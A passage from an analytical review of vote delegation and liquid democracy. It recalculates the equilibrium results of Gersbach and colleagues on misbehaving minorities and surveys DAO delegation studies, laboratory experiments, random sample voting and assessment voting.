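Let W(v, d) be the probability that the good outcome wins when v well-behaving agents vote and d votes are delegated. Each delegated vote goes to a well-behaving voter with probability v / (v + f), so the number of delegated votes that go to well-behaving voters, h, is binomial. The good outcome wins if v + h > f + d − h, and wins half the time if the two sides are equal.

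An agent who votes raises V by one, and an agent who delegates raises D by one. Agents are therefore indifferent when

c = E[W(V + 1, D)] − E[W(V, D + 1)],

where E is the average over all possible values of V and D.

For example, suppose three other agents behave well, two of whom vote and one of whom delegates, and two agents misbehave. If I vote, my side leads by three to two. The delegated vote extends the lead with probability 3/5 and produces a tie with probability 2/5, so the good outcome wins with probability 0.8. If I delegate, there are two voters on each side and two delegated votes, so the good outcome wins with probability 0.5. My voting therefore raises the probability of the good outcome by 0.3.

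Under conventional voting, people who don't vote abstain, which leaves the count unchanged. Delegating changes the count and can hurt the delegator's side. If three well-behaving agents face two misbehaving ones and nobody else delegates, my side is certain to win if I abstain. If I delegate, my vote goes to the other side with probability 2/5 and produces a tie, so my side's chance of winning falls to 0.8.

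When many others delegate, the effect reverses. With about 26 other delegated votes, one more raises those three voters' chance of winning by about 0.003 on average. As the previous section showed, random delegation hurts the leading side most when there are about as many delegated votes as voters, and less beyond that point.

### One misbehaving agent

Gersbach and colleagues solve the model numerically for c = 0.14 and n = 30. With one misbehaving agent, they report that the good outcome wins with probability 0.84 under delegation and 0.80 under conventional voting. In the recalculation below, which is not in the paper, the good outcome is more likely under conventional voting.

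Let x be the expected number of well-behaving agents who vote, so about 30 − x delegate. When f = 1, the benefit of voting depends on how many other well-behaving agents vote.

| Other well-behaving voters | Good outcome wins if I vote | Good outcome wins if I delegate | Benefit of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.022 |
| 3 | Almost 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

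If a well-behaving agent delegates and only a misbehaving agent votes, every delegated vote goes to the misbehaving agent. If the well-behaving agent votes instead, each delegated vote is equally likely to go to either of them, so the well-behaving side wins half the time. When two well-behaving agents vote against one misbehaving agent, the delegated votes usually preserve the well-behaving side's lead but overturn it about 2.5 percent of the time.

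Weighting the benefits by the Poisson probabilities gives the indifference condition

0.14 = e^(−x) [0.5 + 0.475x + 0.022x²/2 + 0.001x³/6].

The solution is x ≈ 2.54, so agents delegate with probability 0.915. The probabilities of zero, one and two well-behaving voters are then 0.079, 0.200 and 0.254, which leaves 0.467 for three or more. The good outcome wins with probability

0.200 × 0.5 + 0.254 × 0.975 + 0.467 ≈ 0.815.

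Under conventional voting, the expected number of votes is also about 2.54, and the good outcome wins with probability 0.820. The difference comes almost entirely from the case with two well-behaving voters, who win for certain when nobody can delegate.

Rounding seems to explain the published figures. Rounding the probability of delegating down from 0.915 to 0.91 raises the expected number of well-behaving voters to 2.7 and gives a figure of 0.84 for delegation. Rounding also lowers the figure for conventional voting to 0.80, so both changes favor delegation.

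With one opponent, an equilibrium in which agents mix voting and delegating exists at almost any cost c up to 1/2. Gersbach and colleagues prove that it exists for every c between e^(−n) (1/2 + n/2 + n²/12) and 1/2. For n = 30, the lower limit is less than 10^(−11).

### Two or more misbehaving agents

When f is at least 2, there can be two such equilibria, one with higher turnout and one with lower. Everyone delegating is also an equilibrium in these examples, because a lone well-behaving voter facing two opponents and about 30 delegated votes would win only about 2 percent of the time, too rarely to justify a cost of 0.14.

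The table compares the published and recalculated probabilities that the good outcome wins in the equilibrium with higher turnout.

| Misbehaving agents | Delegation, published | Conventional, published | Delegation, recalculated | Conventional, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 80% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 76% | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% | 70% | 74% |
| 4 | 63% | 66% | 63% | 70% |
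| 5 | 57% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| 6 | No solution | 61% | No solution | 62% |
| 7 | No solution | 55% | No solution | 56% |
| 8 | No solution | 45% | No solution | 47% |
| 9 or more | No solution | No solution | No solution | No solution |

Where there is no solution, no well-behaving agent votes and the minority is certain to win. In the recalculated figures, conventional voting does better than delegation in every row that has a solution, and its advantage grows with f. Even in the published figures, delegation does better only against one or two opponents. Subtracting the cost of voting hardly affects the comparison, since only a few of the 30 agents incur it.

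Delegation does somewhat better in the equilibrium with lower turnout. Against two opponents, the published probabilities that the good outcome wins are 0.08 with delegation and 0.02 without, but this gap is again due to rounding. The exact figures are about 0.026 and 0.025. The advantage is larger with more opponents. The probabilities are about 0.13 with delegation and 0.10 without against four opponents, and about 0.20 and 0.15 against five. In these equilibria, the misbehaving agents usually outnumber the well-behaving voters, and the randomness of delegation occasionally overturns their lead.

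That is a weak argument for allowing delegation, because the equilibrium with lower turnout is unstable, as it is under conventional voting. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains*, a later paper by Gersbach and colleagues, nevertheless summarises the result in its stronger form, as showing that delegation often produces better outcomes when there are malicious voters.

### Why everyone delegates when the minority is large

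The paper's theorem covers large groups. For any cost c, there is a threshold for f of order 1/c², and for any f above it, there is a threshold for n of order f². If f and n are both above their thresholds, every well-behaving agent delegates, the misbehaving agents receive all the votes, and the bad outcome wins.

The proof shows that the benefit of voting is below c whatever the others do. Gersbach and colleagues divide the possible numbers of well-behaving voters into three cases, using a margin δ:

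- V is below f by at least δ. The misbehaving agents lead among the active voters, and the delegated votes almost always confirm their lead. One more vote for the good outcome would rarely help.
- V is above f by at least δ. The good outcome almost always wins anyway, so another vote is again of little use.
- V is within δ of f. One more vote may matter a great deal, but the number of well-behaving voters rarely falls in so narrow a range.

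The proof bounds each case's contribution to the benefit of voting by c/3. The total benefit is therefore less than c, the cost of voting, so nobody has a reason to vote.

The first two cases require many delegated votes. Suppose one side has δ more active voters than the other, out of a total of about 2f. Among D delegated votes, that side's expected lead is about Dδ/(2f), while the random variation is about √D. The expected lead is much larger than the variation only if D is well above 4f²/δ², so n must be of order f².

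The third case requires a large f. The probability that V equals any particular number near f is at most about 1/√(2πf), and the range contains about 2δ numbers. For the total probability to be below c/3, f must exceed about 5.7δ²/c². The printed proof has 0.78δ²/c² instead, because it replaces a factor that is close to 1 for large f with e². This changes the threshold's constant factor but not its order.

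A larger δ raises the threshold for f but reduces the number of well-behaving agents needed relative to f². For example, if δ grows in proportion to 1/√c, the threshold for f is of order 1/c³ and the threshold for n is of order f²c.

### Where only conventional voting works

Gersbach and colleagues also state that for a middle range of f, again of order 1/c², delegation is certain to fail but conventional voting can still succeed. In their example, with 30 well-behaving agents and a cost of 0.14, this range is six to eight opponents.

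The theorem does not establish such a range, however. It shows that delegation fails above a certain threshold. Conventional voting already fails when f exceeds about 0.16/c², as Gersbach and colleagues found for head starts. Even the printed threshold for delegation, 0.78/c², is almost five times as high.

The middle range also shrinks as the number of well-behaving agents grows. If f stays the same and n increases, there are eventually so many delegated votes that the side with more active voters almost always wins. A well-behaving vote then matters only if it makes or breaks a tie among the active voters, exactly as under conventional voting, so the two indifference conditions become the same in the limit.

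With six opponents and 30 well-behaving agents, the benefit of voting peaks just below 0.14, so the equilibrium narrowly fails to exist. With 60 well-behaving agents, it peaks at about 0.146, so the equilibrium exists, and the good outcome wins about half the time. With eight opponents, more than 600 well-behaving agents are needed. With nine, no number is enough, because conventional voting also fails.

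Delegation most reduces the number of opponents that well-behaving agents can resist when there are about as many delegated votes as active voters. Under a normal approximation, the highest possible benefit of voting against f opponents is then about 1/√(2π × 1.5f) instead of 1/√(2πf), so well-behaving agents can resist about a third fewer opponents. At a voting cost of 0.05, about 126 well-behaving agents can resist 42 opponents with delegation and 63 without it. With 10,000 well-behaving agents, the two limits differ by only one or two opponents.

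The paper advises allowing delegation only if the absolute number of misbehaving agents is guaranteed to be below a threshold. This is sensible, but conventional voting in a large group requires almost the same guarantee. Delegation adds the most danger in fairly small groups, such as committees or new blockchains with few users.

### If people may also abstain

The model requires well-behaving agents to either vote or delegate. Gersbach and colleagues argue that allowing them to abstain would make no difference, because delegating is strictly better than abstaining in every equilibrium with delegation.

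This is correct for the higher-turnout equilibria with one or two opponents, but delegating instead of abstaining raises the good outcome's chance of winning by less than 0.001. In the lower-turnout equilibrium, a proxy is more likely to be misbehaving, and abstaining is slightly better, by about 0.0003 with two opponents. This equilibrium therefore disappears in its original form if people can abstain, which removes most of the remaining evidence in favour of delegation.

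Abstention matters more when f is in the middle range. Suppose people expect nobody to delegate, so some vote and the rest abstain. In the higher-turnout equilibrium with one opponent, the first person to delegate would lower the good outcome's chance of winning by about 0.04, because two well-behaving voters are certain to win only if nobody gives the opponent another vote. Each person who doesn't vote therefore prefers abstaining to delegating.

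The same is true against six or seven opponents when n is 30. As long as people expect others not to delegate, the good outcome can win 62 percent of the time against six opponents and 56 percent against seven, even though delegation is allowed. Against eight, this equilibrium narrowly fails because a delegated vote would help slightly. So in the model, defeat is certain against six or seven opponents because everyone who doesn't vote has to delegate, not merely because delegation is available.

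Expectations still matter because everyone delegating remains an equilibrium. If everyone else delegates, a person who abstains denies the minority one vote but cannot stop it from winning.

### When the number of opponents is unknown

The analysis so far assumes that well-behaving agents know f. If they are very unsure about f or wrongly believe that it is above the threshold, they may all decide not to vote, as under conventional voting.

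The minority would then win under either rule. With conventional voting, the published result would show a handful of votes and very low turnout. With delegation, the bad outcome would appear to win unanimously with full participation, so no one could tell from turnout that a small group had decided the result.

If agents underestimate f, the randomness of delegation can help them. Suppose 30 well-behaving agents expect two opponents and follow the higher-turnout equilibrium, but there are six. On average, about 3.6 of the well-behaving agents vote, and the good outcome wins about 15 percent of the time with delegation and 11 percent without it. Delegation helps because the side with fewer active voters occasionally wins by receiving more of the delegated votes by chance.

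### Well-behaving agents who always vote

Some well-behaving agents may vote out of duty. Evren's altruistic voters would have a similar effect if they cared enough about what others gain. Under conventional voting, each dutiful voter cancels out one misbehaving agent. Gersbach and colleagues point out that this one-for-one cancellation doesn't hold with delegation, because dutiful voters and misbehaving agents also receive other people's votes.

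In an example with eight misbehaving agents, seven dutiful voters, an average of 30 other well-behaving agents and a voting cost of 0.14, the good outcome wins 82 percent of the time under conventional voting, but only about 64 percent when the other well-behaving agents choose between voting and delegating. Under conventional voting, these agents face the same decision as they would against a single opponent. Under delegation, the eight misbehaving agents and seven dutiful voters share the delegated votes, so one more well-behaving voter changes the split much less than it would with one opponent and no dutiful voters.

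Even so, the dutiful voters make a large difference. If delegation were allowed and there were no dutiful voters, nobody would vote and the good outcome would never win. Once there are dutiful voters, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone else to delegate, because the first delegator to vote instead would gain about 0.2.

Delegation can also put a safe majority at risk. If 12 dutiful voters face 8 opponents and everyone else stays home, the good outcome is certain to win. If 30 of those who would have stayed home delegate instead, the opponents receive enough of the delegated votes to win about 3 percent of the time.

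### Trading votes over several rounds

All these results concern a single decision. *Vote Delegation and Misbehavior*, the first version of the paper by Gersbach and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only one misbehaving agent if people can trade votes across a series of decisions.

Suppose 101 people vote on 51 issues, one per round. In each of the first 50 rounds, the attacker gives their vote to a different person, who promises in return to give the attacker their own vote in round 51. The attacker then has 51 of the 101 votes and decides the last issue alone.

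Each trade looks fair to the person who accepts it, who gets one extra vote now and gives up one vote later. The harm comes from the number of people who trade, which nobody making a private deal can see. A limit on the number of misbehaving agents would not prevent this attack, because the attacker gets the extra votes from well-behaving people.

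## How much must people know about their proxies for delegation to help?

In the earlier example of three voters and two delegators, with p at 0.6, A wins with probability 0.648 if the delegators abstain and 0.632 if they delegate at random. If each delegator can instead find a proxy with the same preference, the result is the same as if all five people had voted, and A's probability of winning rises to 0.683. A delegator lacks such a proxy only when all three voters prefer the other option. Those three votes are already a majority of the five, so the delegated votes can't change the result.

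### The break-even point

Suppose both delegators are informed with probability s, and otherwise both delegate at random. A's chance of winning is then 0.683s + 0.632(1 − s), which is higher than 0.648 if s is above about 0.32. (This example and the variations on it below are illustrations, not published results.)

If each delegator is informed independently of the other, the break-even point rises to 0.40. Delegation doesn't help when only one is informed, because A's chance of winning is then exactly 0.648, the same as if both had abstained. Delegators need to know less if the aim is to elect the alternative that most of the five people favour. When the delegators are always either both informed or both uninformed, delegation makes that alternative more likely to win once s is above 0.19.

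In a large and closely divided group, the share of delegators who must be informed for delegation to break even falls as more people delegate. It is about 46 percent with one delegator for every ten voters, 27 percent with as many delegators as voters, and 5 percent with ten delegators for every voter. When there are many delegators, the uninformed ones do little harm, and each informed one still adds an independent opinion.

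A delegator may also know something about one particular voter without being certain. Suppose there is only one delegator, who favours A and is considering a proxy who favours A with probability q. The other two voters each favour A with probability 0.6. The extra vote matters in two cases:

- The proxy favours A and the other two favour B. The vote turns a loss for A into a tie, which raises A's chance by ½ × 0.16q overall.
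- The proxy favours B and the other two favour A. The vote turns a win for A into a tie, which lowers A's chance by ½ × 0.36(1 − q).

The delegator should therefore hand over the vote only if q is above 0.69, so a proxy who is 65 percent likely to agree is worse than no proxy. By the same calculation, a delegator who favours B gains from any proxy who is more than 31 percent likely to favour B. Supporters of the more popular side need to know more about their proxies because a proxy's vote against them is more likely to overturn a victory than a vote for them is to prevent a defeat.

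### Choosing a proxy by expected agreement

Under liquid democracy, people can vote on each issue or delegate to anyone, and proxies can pass on the votes they receive, so a delegator needs to know about more than one person. In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026) model this by giving each person a political position between 0 and 1, a fixed chance of voting in each election, and a tolerance, the greatest distance at which they would accept a proxy. If a person doesn't vote, their vote passes along the chain of delegations to the first person who does. The vote's owner receives a payoff equal to their tolerance minus their distance from whoever casts the vote, or zero if nobody in the chain votes.

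In one of their examples, three people at positions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 vote in 80, 30 and 20 percent of elections, and each has a tolerance of 0.25. The person at 0.3 is equally close to the other two but does better by delegating to the person at 0.4, who votes less often but delegates to the person at 0.2. The vote then has two chances of being cast, and the expected payoff is 0.163 instead of 0.159. If the person at 0.2 delegates to the one at 0.3, the three delegations form a circle, and the votes are lost only when none of the three votes, which happens 11 percent of the time.

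Somebody at 0.8 in the same example would accept the person at 0.6 as a proxy, but that person rarely votes and delegates to somebody at 0.5, who is too far from 0.8. The person at 0.8 does better by not delegating.

Brill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, every connected group of delegators in equilibrium contains exactly one circle of delegations, in which like-minded people use each other as backups. Many researchers have treated such circles as a defect because they can waste votes. In the model, people benefit from having a proxy similar to themselves, not from winning, so it doesn't show how often the majority's choice wins. It also assumes that everybody knows everybody else's position and voting habits.

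A proxy's average rate of agreement with you can be misleading if an event after you delegate affects many proxies at once. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies votes that have a correct answer. People delegate before a public announcement, such as a security audit, and the proxies vote after it. The announcement makes some people more reliable and others less.

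Suppose that ordinary voters are right with probability 0.6 whatever the announcement, and that many specialists are right with probability 0.95 after one announcement and 0.35 after the other. If the announcements are equally likely, the specialists are right 65 percent of the time on average, so they look like better proxies. But a majority vote among many ordinary voters is almost always right. If they all delegate to the specialists, the group is right only about half the time, because most specialists are wrong after the second announcement. The same arithmetic applies to private preferences if "right" means "in favour of A", so A would win almost every large vote among ordinary voters but only about half of those decided by the specialists.

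Gilbert and colleagues show that delegating by average reliability can do lasting harm even in large groups, and that delegating to somebody less reliable on average can help. Their safest rule lets people delegate only to those who are more reliable than they are by some margin after every possible announcement. This restores the guarantees of simpler models, but it may leave few acceptable proxies if the ranking of voters changes with the announcement.

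### When the proxy knows more than the delegator

So far, the best possible proxy has been one who votes exactly as the delegator would have. But a proxy may also know something useful, which gives people a reason to delegate even to somebody whose preferences differ from theirs. This is common in investment funds, where managers traditionally vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest. In 2021, the asset manager BlackRock began letting some clients cast their own votes. By the third quarter of 2025, clients with over $800 billion, more than 20 percent of the eligible assets, had chosen to do so.

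Malenko and Malenko (2023) analyse this choice in *Voting Choice*. A fund owns a company on behalf of its investors, who vote on a proposal. Approval is equally likely to raise or lower everyone's payoff by 1. It also gives each investor a private value x, which averages zero across investors. Only the fund's manager has evidence about the shared effect, and this evidence is right with probability r.

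An investor's vote matters only if the others are evenly split. An investor with a positive x who votes will vote in favour and expects to gain x, since the shared effect averages zero. If the investor delegates, the manager votes in favour half the time, and approval is then worth 2r − 1 + x on average. Delegating is better if ½(2r − 1 + x) exceeds x, which means x is less than 2r − 1. The same limit applies to the size of an opponent's x. With r at 0.75, investors delegate if their private value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the others vote. If r is 0.5, the manager knows nothing useful, so nobody with a preference delegates.

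Malenko and Malenko give an example with five investors and r = 0.75. The share of investors who have moderate views and delegate is 60 percent in one version and 30 percent in the other. The table shows expected welfare per investor. The figures for compulsory voting are calculated from the paper's formula.

| Rule | Moderate views common | Strong views common |
|---|---|---|
| The manager casts all votes | 0.250 | 0.250 |
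| Each investor chooses | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| All investors must vote | 0.103 | 0.145 |

When all investors must vote, the side with more supporters always wins, but welfare is lowest because nobody uses the manager's evidence. When investors can choose, the outcome matches the manager's evidence 94 percent of the time if moderate views are common, but only 76 percent of the time if strong views are. In this example, greater disagreement weakens the case for letting people vote for themselves, because more people give up the benefit of the manager's knowledge.

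An investor's best choice can hurt the others in two ways. An investor who keeps a vote makes the decision less informed for everybody, and has no reason to take this into account. An investor who delegates can hurt people with strong views. The vote is close only if most of the investors who kept their votes oppose the manager's position, since otherwise the manager's block would win easily. One more vote for the manager then defeats the majority of those who care most.

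Which effect is larger depends on how strong the strongest views are. In the first version of the example, investors who vote have private values of 1 on average, ignoring the sign. If this average rose above about 4.4 and the moderates stayed the same, compulsory voting would be the best of the three rules.

The problem is worse when the manager has preferences of her own. If she favours a proposal, even moderate opponents keep their votes, while only the most enthusiastic supporters keep theirs. If the vote is close, she can infer that the supporters who kept their votes care more than the opponents, which gives her another reason to ignore unfavourable evidence. Malenko and Malenko find that she follows her bias more often than when she votes for everyone.

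If the manager is unbiased, the fund could get the same votes without delegation. She could announce what her evidence suggests and let everybody vote, and the moderates would follow her advice while the others ignored it. Malenko and Malenko note that regulations limit how much funds can share in this way. Delegation also affects how much the manager learns. If research is costly and few investors delegate, she has little reason to do any, which makes delegation less attractive. A fund can therefore end up with no delegation and an uninformed manager, even when everyone wants the same thing and would be better off delegating.

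### Do people find suitable proxies?

People who can't observe a proxy's preferences may look for someone similar to themselves. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) simulate this with ballots from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects. Nobody delegated in the real vote, so the ballots show what each person wanted. The simulation uses 222 voters who also answered a survey. The half with the least expertise either stay at home or delegate to experts. Those who delegate prefer experts of a similar age, neighbourhood and political outlook.

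For every pair of projects, the researchers checked whether the same one came out ahead as when everybody voted. The results matched for 84.7 percent of pairs when half the voters stayed at home and 82.5 percent when those voters delegated, so having similar proxies was slightly worse than having none. The people who delegated had an average age of 43, and many of them wanted a free clothes exchange, but the experts were mostly older and gave it few points. It went unfunded in 98 percent of the simulations. When each proxy cast the average ballot of the people they represented, the match rose to 90.8 percent, but a proxy would need to know those people's preferences. In 20 other local elections, the typical effect of delegating to somebody who voted their own preferences was close to zero.

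Real delegators can also look at how a proxy has voted. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) examines whether they respond to that record in MakerDAO, a lending platform on Ethereum. Holders of its token, MKR, can delegate their votes and take them back at any time. The study covers 280 yes-or-no proposals between October 2021 and October 2023, on which 179 delegates and 790 other holders voted.

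Fan and colleagues judged whether a proposal was good for token holders by how the price of MKR moved on the day when one side reached half the expected number of votes. They counted a proposal as good if the yes side was ahead and the price rose relative to the cryptocurrency market, or if the no side was ahead and the price fell. They counted a delegate's vote as correct if it supported a good proposal or opposed a bad one.

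Delegates gained more votes when they voted correctly more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in correctness was associated with an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth in delegated tokens over the next 30 days, compared with average growth of about 2 percent. Delegates who held more MKR were also more likely to vote correctly, while those who held tokens that gave them interests in conflict with MKR holders' were less likely to. Most delegates had no MKR in their public accounts, and some may have hidden conflicting investments in other accounts.

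The price test is rough. By this measure, delegates voted correctly only 44 percent of the time. They voted yes 82 percent of the time, although 153 of the 280 proposals counted as bad. Either they served holders poorly, or one day's price change is a weak guide to a proposal's value. Because most votes are in favour, correct votes also tend to fall on days when the price rose, and holders might delegate more after a rise for unrelated reasons. Fan and colleagues compare votes within the same month, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. All holders also share an interest in the token's price, so the study doesn't test whether people find proxies with the same private preferences.

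Delegators elsewhere seem to use simpler clues. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall summarises his 2024 study with Sho Miyazaki, which covered more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023. Delegates who voted more often received more tokens, so people were not choosing entirely at random. But token holders delegated only about 17 percent of the voting power. The average delegate voted on just 33 percent of proposals, so delegating to them meant abstaining about two times out of three. People who delegated were often already regular voters, and delegation did less to draw in people who had never taken part.

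Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, study Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on how to run it. They find that delegates received more votes if they had submitted successful proposals, owned few votes themselves or had links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in Uniswap. The researchers suggest that the firm may be trying to make control look more dispersed than it is. (Hall's summary appears on the website of the firm's cryptocurrency arm, whose research team he advises.) Preferring delegates who own few votes spreads power more widely, but the MakerDAO results suggest a drawback, since delegates there served holders better when they had more at stake.

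These studies show that delegation isn't random, but an active or successful delegate may still want the opposite of what a delegator wants. The break-even point depends on how often proxies vote as their delegators would have, which these studies don't establish.

### Experiments on delegating to experts

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments on whether people delegate sensibly when they know exactly who the best proxies are. The participants all shared the goal of finding a correct answer, so the results apply to the jury setting and not to private preferences.

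In the first experiment, 300 people in groups of 5 or 15 had to guess which of two boxes contained a prize. Each received a hint. One fifth of each group were experts, whose hints were right 70 percent of the time. The others' hints were right between 50 and 70 percent of the time, and each person knew how accurate their own hint was. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or delegate to a randomly chosen expert. In others, they could vote or abstain.

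Mooers and colleagues prove that, in any group with at least one expert and two non-experts, there is an equilibrium in which some delegation makes the right choice more likely than if everyone votes. But people have to delegate sparingly. In a group of five, only non-experts whose hints are right less than about 54 percent of the time should delegate, which is roughly one in five of them. The group then chooses correctly 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent if everyone votes. If all the non-experts delegate, the group is right only 70 percent of the time, because it relies on a single person's evidence.

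Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as this equilibrium predicts, but they abstained about as often as predicted. Someone whose hint is 55 percent accurate may see that an expert's is 70 percent accurate and delegate without considering how many others will do the same.

The differences in how often groups chose correctly were small and not statistically significant. To compare the two rules more closely, the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment and looked only at decisions in which the rules gave different results. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70 percent of the repetitions for groups of 5 and 67 percent for groups of 15.

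In the second experiment, people had no such figures to compare. The 550 participants, recruited online, saw a cloud of dots for one second and judged whether some of the dots were moving left or right. Delegated votes went to the experts, the people who had recently been most accurate. Delegation was again much more common than abstention. Universal voting did better than delegation in 87, 97 and 95 percent of simulated repetitions for groups of 5, 15 and 125. The experts were only slightly more accurate than everyone else, at 63 percent compared with 58 percent in the easier version of the task.

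A juror who delegates removes a piece of evidence from the count, even if the proxy is an expert. When preferences are private, delegating to a like-minded proxy does not cause this loss. The experiments are therefore a reason for caution about delegating to people because they know more, as moderate investors do in *Voting Choice*.

The same difference matters for alternatives to delegation, such as abstention. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) argues that when there is a correct answer, letting people abstain with some of their votes is generally better than letting them transfer votes to others. Strnad assumes that everybody wants the correct decision and knows how reliable their own judgement is. When a vote is about preferences, somebody who abstains gives up influence without making the result more accurate.

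### Should delegations and proxies' votes be public?

Delegators can learn a lot from a proxy's public voting record. Suppose an A-supporter starts out 60 percent sure that a proxy shares their preference. Like-minded proxies would have voted as the delegator wished on 80 percent of past issues, and other proxies on 40 percent. If the delegator sees one past vote and agrees with it, the probability rises to 75 percent, above the 69 percent needed in the earlier example. If they see five and agree with four, it rises from 60 to 89 percent. Public records also allow more systematic matching. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) compares token holders with their delegates using voting histories and forum discussions. Its approach is inspired by Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps people compare their views with those of political parties.

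Records are much less useful against misbehaving agents, who can behave well until the vote they want to block. A good record can even help them attract delegated votes.

Openness also lets anyone who pays or threatens a proxy check whether the proxy complied. Li and Pournaras mention Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, where people can openly buy the use of delegated votes on individual proposals. They also note that some members of the US Electoral College received death threats in 2016 intended to change or block their votes. A proxy with many votes is an obvious target because a buyer has to persuade only one person.

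Delegators in MakerDAO seem to respond too weakly to their proxies' votes to deter those proxies from taking bribes. The platform paid some delegates up to $12,000 a month, depending partly on how many tokens they represented. Fan and colleagues estimate that the extra delegations from voting more correctly were worth about $236 a month to an average delegate, which a modest bribe could easily exceed.

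When people can also see who has delegated to whom, they may follow the crowd. In the Aarau simulations, Li and Pournaras compare delegations that stay secret until the count with delegations that everyone can see as they happen. The most popular proxy received 14 percent of delegations when they were secret and 64 percent when they were visible and herding was strong. Because half of the voters delegated, that 64 percent amounted to about a third of all votes. If the most popular 30 percent of proxies failed to vote, half of all ballots went uncounted with visible delegations and strong herding, compared with 30 percent with secret delegations.

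In the simulations, people are more likely to choose proxies who are already popular. Nobody has measured how strong this tendency is in delegation, so the researchers assume a rate taken from studies of other online networks. If the tendency is weaker, the difference is smaller.

Li and Pournaras propose encrypting delegations until voting closes. People could change their delegation until then, so someone who had promised a vote buyer to choose a certain proxy could secretly switch, and the buyer could not tell before the count. But the system then publishes everything to let anyone check the result, and a buyer who waits until then to pay can see whether the seller kept the promise. Encryption also can't hide a proxy's vote from buyers forever if delegators are to judge the proxy by it.

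## Which changes to the voting procedure protect the majority?

Delegation works well only if people know something about their proxies. An organiser can also try to protect the majority without knowing anyone's preferences, by changing who votes, the order they vote in, or how many votes a change needs to pass. Each of these helps against some threats but makes others worse.

### A random sample that must vote

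In Random Sample Voting, which David Chaum proposed, a lottery picks a small group and only its members may vote. Suppose each member must cast one vote and 60 percent of a large population favours A. It then takes a group of 67 to give A at least a 95 percent chance of winning, and a group of 133 to give at least a 99 percent chance.

The size of the population hardly affects these numbers, but the size of the majority does.

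| Support for A | People needed for A to win with probability 0.95 | People needed for probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67 | 133 |
| 55% | About 270 | About 540 |
| 52% | About 1,700 | About 3,400 |
| 51% | About 6,800 | About 13,500 |

At a voting cost of 0.05, the voluntary election described earlier attracted about 64 voters and gave A an even chance of winning. A compulsory sample of 67 has almost the same total voting cost but gives A a 95 percent chance, because on average 60 percent of the sample favours A, while the voluntary voters were evenly split.

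Sampling voters also removes the advantage a determined minority gets from always voting while others stay at home. If there are 10,000 well-behaving agents and 100 misbehaving ones, a sample of 67 contains fewer than one misbehaving agent on average.

The guarantee no longer holds if people can ignore the summons. If half of the A-supporters in the sample respond and three quarters of the B-supporters do, a 60 percent majority for A can expect only a tie, however large the sample is. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that an organiser who can't compel or pay people could keep drawing names until enough of them have voted. They note that this works only if willingness to vote is unrelated to preferences.

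The lottery must not be rigged, and people outside the sample have to accept that they have no vote. Bribery is harder before the draw, because a buyer doesn't know whom to pay. Once the names are known, bribing 34 members would be enough to control a group of 67, so the members' identities must stay secret.

### Assessment voting

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, propose a procedure that uses a random sample but lets everyone else vote too. It has two rounds:

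1. A randomly chosen assessment group votes. Its members have to take part, or receive a payment that covers their cost.
2. The organiser publishes the count, and everyone else can then vote or abstain. The alternative with more votes in the two rounds combined wins.

The published lead works like the head starts discussed earlier. Once it reaches roughly 1/(2πc²) votes, nobody votes in the second round, so the assessment group decides the outcome.

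Letting everyone keep the right to vote therefore requires a group large enough to produce a big lead, while a plain sample needs a lead of only one vote. At a cost of 0.05, the lead must be at least 64. With 60 percent support for A, a group of 500 produces an average lead of 100 with a standard deviation of about 22, so the lead is at least 64 about 95 percent of the time. Reaching 99 percent takes about 600 people, compared with 133 in a plain sample.

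When voting is less of a burden, the group must be larger, because it takes a bigger lead to discourage the others from voting. The table gives the group sizes calculated in the 2017 paper and its 2019 successor for 99 percent certainty.

| Voting cost | Lead needed | Group size if 52.5% favour A | Group size if 57.5% favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 4,858 | 668 |
| 0.01 | 1,592 | 45,769 | 13,097 |
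| 0.005 | 6,367 | 152,788 | 47,160 |
| 0.001 | 159,155 | 3,301,394 | – |

These sizes are conservative because they come from a general bound on random variation. At a cost of 0.01 and 52.5 percent support, about 41,000 people would be enough. At a cost of 0.001, the group would include most voters in a small country, so the procedure would be close to compulsory voting.

The savings are largest when the electorate is much bigger than the assessment group. With 10,000 people, 60 percent support for A and a voting cost of 0.05, the average payoff is 0.50 under voluntary voting, where the outcome is a coin toss, and 0.55 under compulsory voting. With an assessment group of 600, it is about 0.595, because A nearly always wins and only 6 percent of people bear the cost. Gersbach and colleagues suggest dividing the Swiss electorate into ten representative groups. Switzerland voted on ten federal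 proposals in 2018, so each group could have voted first on one of them.

Like other head starts, a small lead can hurt the side that has it. Members of the assessment group may therefore have a reason to vote against their own preference, to avoid giving their side such a lead. A large assessment group removes this incentive.

Whether assessment voting helps depends on the people who always vote. If they are numerous and representative, the majority wins an ordinary election anyway, and an assessment group only adds to the cost. If they are evenly divided even though most people favour A, and both sides have the same voting cost, each side is equally likely to win an ordinary election, however high turnout is. Assessment voting then helps, but only if the lead is large enough to outweigh random differences in how many people on each side always vote.

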